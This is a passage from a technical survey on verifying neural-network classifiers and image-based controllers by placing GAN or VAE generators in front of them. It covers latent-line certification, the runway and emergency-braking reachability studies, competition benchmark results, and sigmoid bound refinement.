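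The main test used 100 pairs of photographs whose labels matched on all 40 attributes. Each pair was encoded as two latent vectors, and the goal was to determine how often the detector's answer for an attribute stays the same along the segment between them. ApproxLine bounded the average probability to within 0.002 and took less than 30 seconds on average.

The exact method took a similar time but often ran out of memory on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes. Sampling often hit the time limit of 60 seconds. When either happened, Mirman and colleagues recorded the useless bound [0, 1], so the average bounds for these two methods are much wider partly because of the hardware and the time limit. Still, sampling to this precision takes a lot of computation. A 99.99% confidence interval of width 0.002 needs nearly four million samples when the probability is close to one half.

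On smaller networks for handwritten digits, the exact method did not run out of memory and gave perfect bounds, but it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Merging therefore saves time on networks of that size but isn't necessary.

Two further experiments used segments with a clearer meaning. In the first, Mirman and colleagues flipped a photograph left to right and joined the latent vectors of the two versions, so that the head appeared to turn. Even with the worst of four generators, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same throughout the turn, and the other eight did change at some point. Computing each set of probability bounds took under 50 seconds, and the widest gap between lower and upper bounds was below 0.000003.

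For the second, they moved one face in the direction that adds a moustache. They proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same. The attribute "no beard" kept its original value for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

As with the runway images, the generator may be the cause of a failure. If the classifier's prediction of "young" changes as a head turns, the generator may have produced an older face.

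### Giving the line a meaning

A segment between two encoded images may not follow the change an engineer has in mind. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) raises three objections to GenProve's approach. It needs an image at each end of the segment, but a second photograph may not exist, for example one of the same dog standing up. A segment between two head positions may also change the face's gender. The path from a digit to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through a copy rotated by 90°.

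The GCert framework starts from one image and chooses a direction in latent space. It uses the Jacobian matrix, which records how fast each pixel changes as each latent value changes. After removing small effects as noise, GCert factors the matrix into perpendicular directions, some of which change the image while the rest leave it nearly unchanged. To change only the eyes, GCert finds directions that affect the eye region and projects them onto directions that leave the background alone. The latent region is the segment from z to z + δv, where v is the chosen direction and δ is the largest change of interest.

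The Jacobian describes only very small steps from z. A direction that opens the eyes at first could start to alter something else further along, and the factorization doesn't rule this out.

GCert also retrains the generator so that images change smoothly along a segment. During training, it picks two latent vectors and a point between them, and penalizes the generator if the image at that point is far from the corresponding blend of the end images. This pushes the generator towards the blends that Mirman and colleagues call nonsensical. A generator that met this target perfectly would be affine and could only fade one picture into another. GCert also keeps the generator's original training objective, which counteracts this by favoring realistic images.

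Yuan and colleagues argue that a segment then contains every intermediate image and no others, so a complete verifier can give a definite answer for, say, all rotations up to 30°. However, the training penalty encourages smoothness without guaranteeing it. They tested rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing on 10,000 sampled points, and every image stayed within the intended range. The verifier's result can therefore be exact for the segment, but the evidence that the segment matches the real set of rotations comes from samples.

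### What GCert accepts and how precise it is

GCert can retrain any common type of generator, but the exact chain of segments requires a piecewise affine one. Yuan and colleagues made two GANs piecewise affine, DCGAN for digits and WGAN for 64×64 faces, by replacing the final sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent with a combination of ReLUs. They also edited 256×256 faces with StyleGAN, a larger GAN, but those images were too big for the verifiers of the time.

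In a comparison, GCert gave tighter average bounds than DeepG, which computes bounds on the pixels of a rotated or shifted image directly from the geometry. For rotations of up to 30° either way, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG, on a scale from 0 to 1. For shifts of up to four pixels, the gaps were 0.087 and 0.144. GCert took about 0.2 seconds per image and DeepG over 2 seconds, but GCert ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on ordinary processors. GCert also needed about 150 seconds of training beforehand.

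GCert's gaps may be narrower partly because its generator misses some true rotations of the digit. GCert's bounds cover only the rotated digits that the generator produces, whereas DeepG's cover every true rotation.

GCert combined with ExactLine took one to four seconds to analyze a digit, for classifiers with three to six layers. It found the largest change that left each classifier's label the same. For two classifiers with the same six-layer design, training on rotated, shifted and scaled digits raised the average tolerance to rotation from 72.3° to 90.0°.

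Yuan and colleagues used GenProve on a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person, to bound how often its answer stays the same after an edit. When the edit changed the head's orientation, the answer stayed the same on at least 97.6% of the segment on average. When it opened or closed the eyes, or added glasses, the answer stayed the same on between 60.3% and 69.7%. The gap of more than nine percentage points between these lower and upper bounds is far wider than the gaps Mirman and colleagues reported for their own networks.

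The largest images they verified were 256×128 road scenes. A generator called CycleGAN added rain or fog to a photograph, and only the strength of the weather varied. An incomplete verifier proved that a steering network kept its decision for 97.5% of 500 scenes in light rain and 61.7% in heavy fog, and left the other cases undecided.

### Beside the line

A proof along a segment covers one path of variation for one starting image. Proving that an attribute stays the same while one man's head turns does not prove it for another man, or for the same man with a slightly different latent vector. In a 32-dimensional latent space, a segment has no volume, so a latent vector drawn from the usual normal distribution has zero probability of landing on a verified segment, even if a million segments have been verified.

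A classifier can fail arbitrarily close to a verified line. For example, if the latent vector has two values and the margin is 0.1 − 100·ReLU(z₂), the margin is 0.1 everywhere on the line z₂ = 0 but −0.1 at z₂ = 0.002. If the margin is at least m on a segment and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the property also holds at every point closer than m/L to the segment, which is a distance of 0.001 in this example.

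Lines are more useful for finding failures in a larger region, because one counterexample on a segment disproves the property for any region that contains the segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine as a quick search for counterexamples before starting a slower complete verifier.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) later extended the exact method to two dimensions in *SyReNN*. *SyReNN* starts with a flat polygon instead of a segment and cuts it along the lines where ReLUs switch on or off. The verifier can then decide the property by comparing scores at the corners of the resulting pieces. With a suitable generator, this could cover every combination of two changes, such as head orientation and lighting.

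Three layers of 100 neurons can divide a line into at most about a million pieces and a plane into at most about 129 billion, according to a bound by Montúfar restated in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025). Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the exponential worst case did not occur in their experiments, which used SyReNN to explain classifications, draw decision boundaries and repair networks.

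In 2025, Giacomarra, Hosseini, Paoletti and Francesca Cairoli took a different approach to larger latent regions. They used neural network verifiers to search the latent spaces of GANs and diffusion models for regions in which every output meets a given specification, then restricted the generator to those regions. The method excludes any part of latent space that the verifier cannot certify. Their four benchmarks involve planning rather than image classification.

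## How large a GAN generator can be verified?

The image from a vehicle's camera changes with position, heading and scenery, often all at once, so a proof along a line in latent space covers too little for most controllers. Katz and colleagues verified their runway network over a four-dimensional region. Two of the dimensions describe the aircraft's state, and the other two are latent values that account for all other variation in the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. They used a very small generator to make the verification feasible.

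### A simpler copy of the trained GAN

The steering network takes greyscale images of 8×16 pixels as input. Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN, a DCGAN, to produce such images from 10,000 examples taken from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. Most verification tools of the time accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise affine activations, so the researchers trained a second generator of that type to imitate the DCGAN and verified it instead.

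The replacement has four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues chose this size because it was large enough to produce realistic images but small enough for their tool. Training reduced the pixel-by-pixel difference between its images and the original generator's for the same random inputs. It also gave a small reward for images that the GAN's discriminator rated as real.

The proof therefore covers only the images that the copy can produce. Because the GAN was itself only a stand-in for the camera, the copy's match to real images matters more than its match to the GAN. Katz and colleagues checked the match to real images directly against the training set. They also ran the steering network on real and generated images. Its errors had a similar spread on both, and the aircraft followed similar paths from nine starting positions.

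The steering network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The joined network has about 203,000 weights in the version that the annual verification competition now uses, according to Ladner and colleagues.

### From one image to a whole taxi run

The aim was to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it ends up near the centreline. Both properties involve a long series of images, and each image depends on how the aircraft responded to the previous one.

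Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into a grid of 128×128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could produce from any state in the cell and any latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. They used a modified version of DeepZ, which propagates zonotopes through the layers, and split the inputs until each bound was within 0.0001 of the true extreme. They then used the equations of motion to compute a rectangle of possible next states, and counted every cell that the rectangle touched as reachable.

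The rest of the analysis is a search through the finite map formed by these links between cells. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays on the runway. The analysis gives no answer for some cells near the edges where the aircraft points outwards, but there it probably leaves the runway because it has no time to turn. For the second property, Katz and colleagues started from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The set of reachable states shrank for 16 seconds to a small area around the centreline and then stopped changing.

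They give no running time. A later study, which repeated the analysis with more precise methods, does.

### Two ways to lose precision

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) showed in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that the runway analysis counted as reachable many states that the aircraft could never reach, and they identified two causes.

The first arises within a single step. The earlier method bounds the steering angle for a cell, then combines the most extreme states in the cell with the most extreme angles. Suppose a vehicle's position x lies between −1 and 1, the controller steers by u = −x, and the next position is x + u/2. That equals x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the vehicle moves towards the centre. A verifier that uses only the separate bounds on x and u, both −1 to 1, has to allow any next position between −1.5 and 1.5, so it can't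 rule out that the vehicle is moving away from the centre. Separate bounds lose precision here, as they did in the three-pixel example.

The second cause is the grid. After each step, the method rounds the reachable set up to whole cells and starts the next step from all of those cells, so the rounding errors build up over many steps.

To fix the first problem, Cai and colleagues made the equations of motion part of the network, so that the verifier could follow each state through the image, the steering angle and the movement. They first tried this with α,β-CROWN. The equations contain the tangent of the steering angle, which grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. The tool's initial bounds on the angle were so loose that they went past 90°, so the bounds on the next state became infinite.

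Cai and colleagues then used nnenum, which can analyze a ReLU network exactly. It divides the input region into pieces on which the network is affine and represents the output of each piece as a star set, which records how the outputs depend on the inputs. They passed the star sets through linear approximations of the equations of motion and bounded the approximation error. This approach needs a network of moderate size with only ReLU activations, and the small runway network qualifies.

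They fixed the second problem by unrolling the control loop. A two-step network contains the generator, the steering network and the equations of motion, followed by a second copy of all three. The verifier passes the star sets from the first step straight into the second, and rounds to whole cells only after both. Each copy of the generator has its own latent values because the scenery may change between images, so the two-step runway network has six inputs, compared with four for the one-step network. The method also computes the states reachable after a single step, since otherwise it could miss an aircraft that leaves the runway in between.

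The table compares the three methods. The first column of figures gives the number of cells reachable after two steps from a single starting cell. The second gives the number that remain once the reachable set stops changing, starting from the same wide range of states as before. Running times for the two newer methods come from the appendices of the longer version, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

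| Method | Cells after two steps | Cells at convergence | Computing time for all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 55 | 661 | not given |
| One-step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Two-step | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The earlier method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's, but the second step multiplied the computing time by 77, from about 11 seconds per cell to more than 14 minutes. The work ran in parallel on machines of different speeds, so the totals are only a rough guide. Exact analysis probably explains much of the increase in time, because each affine piece from the first copy of the network can split into many more in the second.

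The earlier method was already precise enough to prove useful properties of the original system, but the newer methods helped more on harder variants. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, while the earlier method and the one-step method could not. When they trained the controller for a shorter time, so that it returned to the centreline more slowly, only the earlier method failed.

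### Larger generators for emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also verified a system that had to stop a car before it hit a stationary vehicle. Its generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent values, and produces a 32×32 image. One version works in greyscale and has eight convolutional layers, four in the generator and four in the controller. The other works in colour and has 22 convolutional layers and two attention layers. Each colour image has 3,072 values, 24 times as many as a runway image.

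These networks are too large for exact analysis and include activations other than ReLU. Cai and colleagues therefore used α,β-CROWN, which could handle the equations of motion this time because they are linear. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a grid of 100×100 cells. For each starting cell, they ran simulations and found the smallest block of cells that contained all the results, then used the tool to try to prove that no state could end up outside the block. If the proof failed, they enlarged the block and tried again.

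They also ran 5,000 simulations from each cell to find cells where the car can crash. The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each method proved safe.

| Network and control rate | Crash found in simulation | Proved safe, one-step | Two-step | Three-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 Hz | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 |
| Convolutional, 10 Hz | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 |
| Convolutional, 5 Hz | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 |
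| Transformer, 10 Hz | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 |

(The appendix to the 2024 version gives the same counts with the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz swapped.)

At 20 Hz, the one-step method couldn't prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving, because it rounds the reachable states out to whole cells. Consider the cell with distances from 59.4 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 0.3 metres per second. In one step of 0.05 seconds, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres. Some cars still cross into the next cell, so the analysis has to treat that whole cell as reachable, including positions 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. The next step starts from there and reaches the cell after it. In the analysis, the car therefore approaches at up to 12 metres per second and can hit the obstacle after about five seconds.

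Rounding can also cancel the effect of the brakes. A car that slows from 0.3 to 0.2 metres per second stays in the same speed band, so the analysis must assume 0.3 again at the next step. Unrolling gives the car more time to slow down before the next rounding, and the two-step method proves this cell safe.

A lower control rate has the same effect because each step lasts longer. The controller gets slightly worse, with 4.4% more crash cells at 5 Hz than at 20 Hz, but the verifier proves far more cells safe. The number of cells proved safe depends mainly on the time between roundings. When that time is 0.1 seconds, the verifier proves 384 cells safe with two steps at 20 Hz and 390 with one step at 10 Hz. At 0.2 seconds, it proves 2,892 safe with two steps at 10 Hz and 2,859 with one step at 5 Hz.

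In each of these pairs, one method passes through the generator and controller twice and the other only once, but they prove almost the same number of cells safe. The second pass evidently lost little precision, so the grid limited the results more than the bounds on the networks did.

Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because the unrolled network grew with each step and α,β-CROWN took longer to analyze it. Three copies of the convolutional version have 24 convolutional layers and 14 inputs: distance, speed and three sets of four latent values. Three copies of the transformer version have 66 convolutional layers and six attention layers. For the convolutional version, the total time rose from 125 hours with one step to 374 with three, or from about 45 seconds to just over two minutes per cell.

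This increase is much gentler than the runway network's, probably because bound propagation doesn't have to follow every affine piece. The braking networks also had an easier latent region.

### How much of the latent space the proof covers

In the braking proofs, each latent value stays between −0.01 and 0.01. During training, the latent values came from a standard normal distribution, which falls in that range about 0.8% of the time. The probability that all four do so is

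0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about four in a billion. For each distance, the proof therefore covers little more than a single image and its closest neighbours in latent space. The runway study covered much more. Its latent values were uniform between −1 and 1 during training, and the range from −0.8 to 0.8 in both dimensions contains 64% of that square.

The braking results show that the method can handle a large generator, but they provide little evidence of how the controller performs with different vehicles, weather or backgrounds. Cai and colleagues say the method still needs to scale better, including to wider latent ranges and more latent values.

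Cai and colleagues' guarantee is stronger in one respect than a real car needs. The latent values can change freely within their tiny permitted range at every step, so the proof covers scenery that changes 20 times a second. Real scenery changes more smoothly. If one set of latent values could serve for several steps, the unrolled network would have fewer inputs and the verifier would have fewer impossible sequences to rule out. Cai and colleagues suggest video GANs, which generate a series of related images, as a future direction.

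### Results at the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition includes a benchmark based on each of these systems. LinearizeNN uses the four-input runway network. For each of 60 regions, the verifier must prove that the network's output stays close to a given linear function of the inputs. With such a proof, an engineer can replace the network with the linear function, plus a known error, when analyzing the aircraft's motion.

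The other benchmark, cGAN, has 21 cases and eight networks. The first half of each network generates an image of a car, as in the distance example at the start. The second half is a discriminator that estimates the distance and predicts whether the image is real. The networks include convolutional and transformer designs and have between 500,000 and 68 million weights. They take five inputs, all limited to small ranges, and the time limit averages about 17 minutes per case.

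Ladner and colleagues' results differ widely between the two benchmarks. Of the 60 LinearizeNN properties, 59 are true and one is false. Of the 21 cGAN properties, the sound tools together proved nine and found counterexamples to the other 12. The table lists the eight sound tools with valid results on both benchmarks.

| Verifier | LinearizeNN proofs (of 59) | cGAN proofs (of 9) | cGAN counterexamples (of 12) |
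|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 8 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 59 | 8 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 59 | 8 | 11 |
| NeuralSAT | 59 | 4 | 12 |
| NNV | 59 | 0 | 11 |
| CORA | 59 | 0 | 7 |
| n2v | 53 | 0 | 6 |
| nnenum | 59 | 0 | 1 |

Nine tools, including SobolBox and Bright, decided all 60 LinearizeNN cases. Bright did not enter the cGAN benchmark. SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. This method is unsound, according to the tool's own description. On the cGAN benchmark, SobolBox claimed nine proofs of true properties, more than any sound tool, but it also gave two wrong answers. Agate, an early prototype, was a fifth tool with no cGAN proofs. It lost points on 18 of the 21 cases after a late bug had made its counterexamples invalid.

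The runway network is now easy for most complete verifiers, though they still need to split the problem. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties.

On the cGAN benchmark, the leading tools usually found a counterexample in about a second, while proofs took from a few seconds to several minutes. Searching for a counterexample only requires running the network forwards many times, which is quick even for a large network. This explains how NNV could find 11 of the 12 counterexamples without proving anything.

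The published results show that verifiers can often decide a property of a convolutional or transformer generator within minutes, as long as there are few inputs and they vary little. The results don't establish that tools can verify the largest generator, which has 68 million weights. They identify each case by number and don't match it to a network, so that generator may have appeared only in cases with counterexamples.

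### Little change since 2023

The best tools have done well on the cGAN benchmark from the start. α,β-CROWN decided all 21 cases at the 2023 competition, and three tools did so in 2025. The scores of 20 in 2026 could be due to one harder case rather than worse tools. The number of true properties rose from eight in 2023 to nine in 2025, so at least some of the cases changed between those years.

Results further down the table have varied more from year to year. nnenum proved six cGAN properties in 2023 and seven in 2025, but none in 2026. Over the same years, NNV went from three to five to none, and NeuralSAT from three to nine to four. A zero in one year is weak evidence that a method can't handle GANs. The benchmark has kept the same general design, so new tool versions, different settings or changed cases are more likely explanations for the drops.

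Nine tools decided all 60 cases of the runway benchmark in 2026, up from six in 2025. NNV improved from 41 cases to 60.

### Network size against region size

Upsampling adds many neurons to a convolutional generator. The greyscale braking generator starts from a 2×2 grid of features and enlarges it in three stages, to 6×6, 14×14 and 30×30. The enlargement is linear, but a layer of ReLUs follows each stage. The number of channels halves from one stage to the next while the number of positions grows roughly fivefold, so each layer has more than twice as many ReLUs as the one before. The three layers together have about 46,000 ReLUs, compared with 1,024 in the runway generator.

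The larger generator could be verified because its latent region was tiny, which left most ReLUs stable. The runway study used a small generator with a wide latent region. Neither study verified a large generator over a wide region, and the competition's cGAN cases also use small ranges.

The effect of attention on verification time is harder to isolate. At 10 Hz, the transformer and convolutional versions of the braking system had almost identical numbers of provably safe cells. With one step, the transformer version took 2,631 hours, 21 times the convolutional version's 125. But the transformer version also has colour images and nearly three times as many convolutional layers, so attention accounts for an unknown share of the difference. The competition's vision transformers have far fewer weights than any cGAN network and are still hard to verify, but all 3,072 of their pixel values can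 vary independently. Networks with attention seem to be verifiable when a few inputs vary slightly, though this takes a lot of computing time.

Because the runway network uses ReLU activations, Cai and colleagues could analyze it exactly and avoid the infinite bounds caused by the hyperbolic tangent. The braking generators end in a hyperbolic tangent, which ruled out exact analysis, but α,β-CROWN still proved thousands of cells safe. ReLU activations therefore still help, but they are no longer the near-requirement they were in 2021.

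Verification is also easier when the generator runs only once per image. Each extra pass adds another copy of the generator's layers and, in a control loop, another set of latent values.

Any method that splits the input region needs the number of inputs to be small, but a small number isn't sufficient. The competition's two benchmarks have four and five inputs, yet CORA, NNV and nnenum proved everything on one and nothing on the other. In a control system, the number of state variables also matters, because the grid has to cover every combination of their values. Adding a third variable with 100 divisions would increase the braking system's grid from 10,000 cells to a million. At 45 seconds per cell, the one-step analysis of the convolutional version would then take about 12,500 hours, or 17 months, on a single machine.

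Verified generators still produce far smaller images than an ordinary camera does. According to the 2024 version, the original runway images were 200×360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values per image. The verified braking generator for colour images produces 3,072 values per image.

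## Are VAE decoders easier to verify than GAN generators?

A verifier analyzes only the trained network, so a VAE decoder is as hard to verify as a GAN generator with the same layers and weights. Both turn a latent vector into an image in a single pass, provided the verifier uses the decoder's mean image rather than sampled pixels. Mirman and colleagues, for example, used the same decoder design for their VAEs and their adversarially trained autoencoders.

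In practice, decoders and GAN generators may differ in size, in the number of latent values, in the output activation and in the latent regions that engineers choose. The output activation matters less than it may seem. Decoders often end in a sigmoid and GAN generators in a hyperbolic tangent, but

tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1,

so a verifier that can handle one can handle the other by rescaling the neighbouring layers.

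The choice of latent region depends more on how the generator was trained. Both families draw latent vectors from a known distribution, so a wide box around the origin means much the same for either. A VAE also has an encoder that gives the latent vector of any particular photograph, whereas an engineer using a plain GAN has to search for that vector before defining a region around it. The encoder makes it easier to specify what a proof covers but doesn't reduce the computation needed to find the proof.

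### A decoder in front of a clothing classifier

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called DFV, which places a decoder in front of the network under test as extra layers so that existing tools can analyze the composed network without modification. The latent region is a box in which each latent value ranges from −c to c standard deviations of the normal distribution used in training.

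Toledo and colleagues tested 20 properties of a small classifier of clothing images. One property is that every image classified as a sneaker gets a higher score for "sandal" than for "shirt". Ten of the properties, including this one, apply only to images given a particular label, while the other ten are score comparisons that must hold for every image. Without a decoder, these images include random noise, and none of the three verifiers (Neurify, VeriNet and nnenum) proved any of the properties.

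To get all three verifiers to run with a decoder, they had to make it tiny. It had two latent values and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. Only VeriNet accepted activations other than ReLU, so they replaced the final sigmoid with

ReLU(1 − ReLU(0.5 − 0.25x)),

which is 0 up to x = −2, 1 from x = 2 onwards and a straight line in between.

With this decoder and c = 3, nnenum returned 25 proofs. Toledo and colleagues ran each property five times, so some of the 25 must be repeats, and they could cover as few as five different properties. The box holds 99.5% of a two-dimensional normal distribution, so each proof covers nearly everything the decoder produces. However, a decoder this small can produce only a limited range of clothing.

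A box of the same width covers less of the distribution when there are more latent values. With 512 of them, c = 3 covers 25%. Toledo and colleagues write that c = 5 covers 99.99994%, but that figure applies to a single latent value.

The decoder also made the counterexamples more useful. Many of them resembled boots, trousers or sandals, whereas without the decoder the tools returned images that looked like noise or blocks of similar pixels. Toledo and colleagues scored each image by how closely a larger VAE could reproduce it, and the decoder raised the median score from under 0.1 to above 0.6. This score probably favours images made by another VAE, but the difference is also visible in the images themselves.

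### Comparing decoders without proofs

Toledo and colleagues then compared 90 decoders, with 1 to 32 latent values, one to four hidden layers and 16 to 256 neurons per layer. The verifiers could not handle the larger networks, so the team replaced them with projected gradient descent, which follows the slope of the output towards a violation. This method can find counterexamples but cannot prove that a property holds.

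Decoders with more layers led to fewer counterexamples, but the images were better. Among decoders with eight latent values, the median similarity score rose from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.79 with four. The search usually took less than a second whatever the design, but search time is a poor guide to how long a proof would take.

Their only direct comparison of a VAE with a GAN has the same limitation. It used DroNet, a network that steers a drone from 200×200-pixel greyscale images, and ten properties such as "if the probability of collision is low, the drone does not turn sharply". Both generators had 512 latent values. Over five runs of each property, the search found 28 violations across six properties with the VAE and nine across two properties with the GAN. The median time to find a violation was 146 seconds with the VAE and 259 seconds with the GAN, but the difference was not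 statistically significant.

The VAE was fully connected and had about 5,000 neurons, whereas the GAN was convolutional and had 3.84 million, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the network design. The search may have found fewer violations with the GAN because the GAN's images were easier for DroNet, or because searching a larger network was less successful. A fair test of the two families would use the same layers, the same number of latent values and equally probable regions, and would count proofs.

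### Learning the changes to one image

Toledo and colleagues asked about everything a decoder can produce. An engineer may instead want to know how a classifier handles foggy or dusk versions of one street photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* how a conditional VAE can learn such changes from pairs of images, an original and a changed version of it.

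Their model has three parts. The encoder sees both images of a pair and produces a latent vector. The decoder G receives this vector along with the original and tries to reproduce the changed version. The prior network sees only the original, x, and predicts which latent vectors its changed versions are likely to have. Its prediction consists of a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each latent value. The set of changed images is then

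S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·u) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε},

where σ(x) multiplies u value by value.

Because the decoder receives the original image, the latent vector only has to describe the change. Wong and Kolter say that this avoids the blur typical of VAEs. Giving the decoder the image also simplifies verification, because the image x stays fixed throughout a proof and μ(x) and σ(x) are therefore constants. The prior network runs once, before the proof begins, and neither it nor the encoder is part of the composed network.

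The centre of the ball, u = 0, corresponds to an average change to the image. If the model learned from sheared digits, the centre corresponds to a digit with a typical amount of shear, and a small ball around it may not include the original digit.

### What the radius means

The radius ε is measured in standard deviations of the prior network's prediction. To choose it, Wong and Kolter measure how far the encoder's latent vector lies from the centre for each held-out validation pair, and take the largest distance. This gave a radius of 14 for rotated, resized and moved digits, and 28 for small photographs with 12 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression.

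These numbers look large because distances grow with the number of latent values. A random vector of k standard normal values typically has a length of about √k. The digit model has 128 latent values, so its latent vectors typically have a length of about 11.3, and a ball of radius 14 holds nearly all of the distribution.

A smaller radius can exclude whole types of corruption. Half of the corruptions applied to the photographs had latent vectors within 3.9 of the centre. At a radius of 5, the set included all the defocus blur, motion blur and compression, but left out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion.

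Wong and Kolter prove that if a model's reconstruction error and the gap between its encoder and prior network are below certain limits, some latent vector within a stated radius reproduces the changed image in a pair to within a stated error. That error shrinks to zero as training approaches its theoretical optimum, but they acknowledge that VAEs usually fall short of this optimum in practice.

There is no matching guarantee that the set excludes unrealistic images. Training reduces the average error over latent vectors, but that average can be low even if the error has a narrow spike. Wong and Kolter give a function that reaches height a at zero and falls to zero at a distance of 1/a² on both sides. With a = 100, its average under a normal distribution is below 0.01, although its peak is 100. A verifier has to cover the peak too, so one small patch of bad images in the latent region can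 make verification fail even if the property holds everywhere else.

Wong and Kolter trained classifiers on the learned changes and certified them by randomized smoothing rather than with a verifier of the kind discussed here. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. At the highest noise level they tried, it certified 39.4% of the photographs at a radius of 3.9 and none at 10.2.

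### Why sigmoids stop a piecewise affine solver

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) connected conditional VAEs to classifiers and aimed to prove that properties of the combined network hold without exception. Their decoders used ReLUs in the hidden layers and one sigmoid per pixel value, or 784 sigmoids for a digit image and 3,072 for a small colour photograph.

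Earlier studies of generators mostly used piecewise affine networks to avoid sigmoids, because a solver can split a ReLU into affine pieces but not a sigmoid. The usual workaround was to enclose each sigmoid between two lines and solve the resulting problem. If the solver then reported a counterexample, it could be spurious, meaning that it used a point between the lines but off the curve. The solver could not continue from there, even if it had time left.

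Wu and colleagues adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from software verification. It starts with a rough approximation and improves it only where it produces a spurious counterexample.

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two lines, using bound propagation to find the range of its input. Keep the ReLUs exact.
2. Give the approximate network to Marabou, a solver for piecewise affine networks. If Marabou proves the property, it also holds for the real network, because the lines enclose every value that the sigmoids can take.
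3. If Marabou reports a counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true value for its input. If they all agree, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
4. If some disagree, add a new bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at that input. Choose the slopes so that the false point is excluded and the whole curve is kept. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4. The curve rises from 0.5 to 0.982 and lies above the straight line joining its ends, so that line is a valid lower bound. Marabou reports a counterexample in which the input is 2 and the output is 0.75. This point is above the line, but the sigmoid's true output at 2 is 0.881. The new lower bound runs straight from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881) and then to (4, 0.982). It rules out the counterexample and reduces the largest gap between the bound and the curve from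 0.14 to 0.04. It also has a bend, like a ReLU, so Marabou can split on it.

One new bound is enough to exclude a counterexample, but adding one per round would take many rounds, and adding one for every sigmoid that disagrees could make the problem too large. Wu and colleagues allow up to 30 new bounds in the first round and double the limit in each later round. They prove that the method is sound but not that it always finishes, and in practice they stop it after 20 minutes.

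Alexander Robey, one of the co-authors, restates the method and the experiments in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

### How much the refinement gained

For each of 100 test images, Wu and colleagues increased the radius in steps of 0.02 until the solver could no longer prove that the classifier kept the right label. They compared three methods: linear bounds alone, linear bounds with Marabou splitting the ReLUs, and the full method with refinement. The table shows the average radius proved for four of their ten pairs of networks. Both digit rows use the same classifier, and both photograph rows share a different one.

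| Change and generator | Linear bounds | With ReLU splitting | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared digits, 200 hidden neurons | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Sheared digits, 400 hidden neurons | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 |
| Foggy photographs, 1×1 filters | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| Foggy photographs, 3×3 filters | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 |

Refinement increased the radius for all ten pairs, by 5% to 13% over ReLU splitting, but the average gain was always less than one step of the search. ReLU splitting had already increased the radius by 25% to 41% over linear bounds, so the ReLUs caused more of the lost precision than the sigmoids did. Refinement also took longer. In the first row, the average time at the largest proved radius rose from 8 seconds to 84, although the larger radius was also harder to verify.

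The selective approach was still worthwhile. When Wu and colleagues instead gave every sigmoid bounds with two or three segments from the start, the average radius in the first row was 0.137, slightly worse than with plain lines. Refinement helped much more on one ordinary classifier with nine layers of 100 sigmoid neurons. Starting from a tighter relaxation called PRIMA, it raised the number of local robustness proofs for that classifier from 57 to 96.

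Each generator has its own prior network and therefore its own σ(x), so a radius of 0.157 for one may represent a smaller change to the image than 0.118 for another. Wu and colleagues point out that radii are relative to the model. The radius in the table fell by a quarter when the hidden layer doubled, but that is not enough to conclude that a larger generator is harder to verify.

### The kind of change matters too

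Wu and colleagues also trained generators for six kinds of change to digits, each with 400 hidden neurons and eight latent values, and joined them to classifiers that all had the same design. The table shows for how many of 100 images they proved that the label stayed the same.

| Change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
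| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

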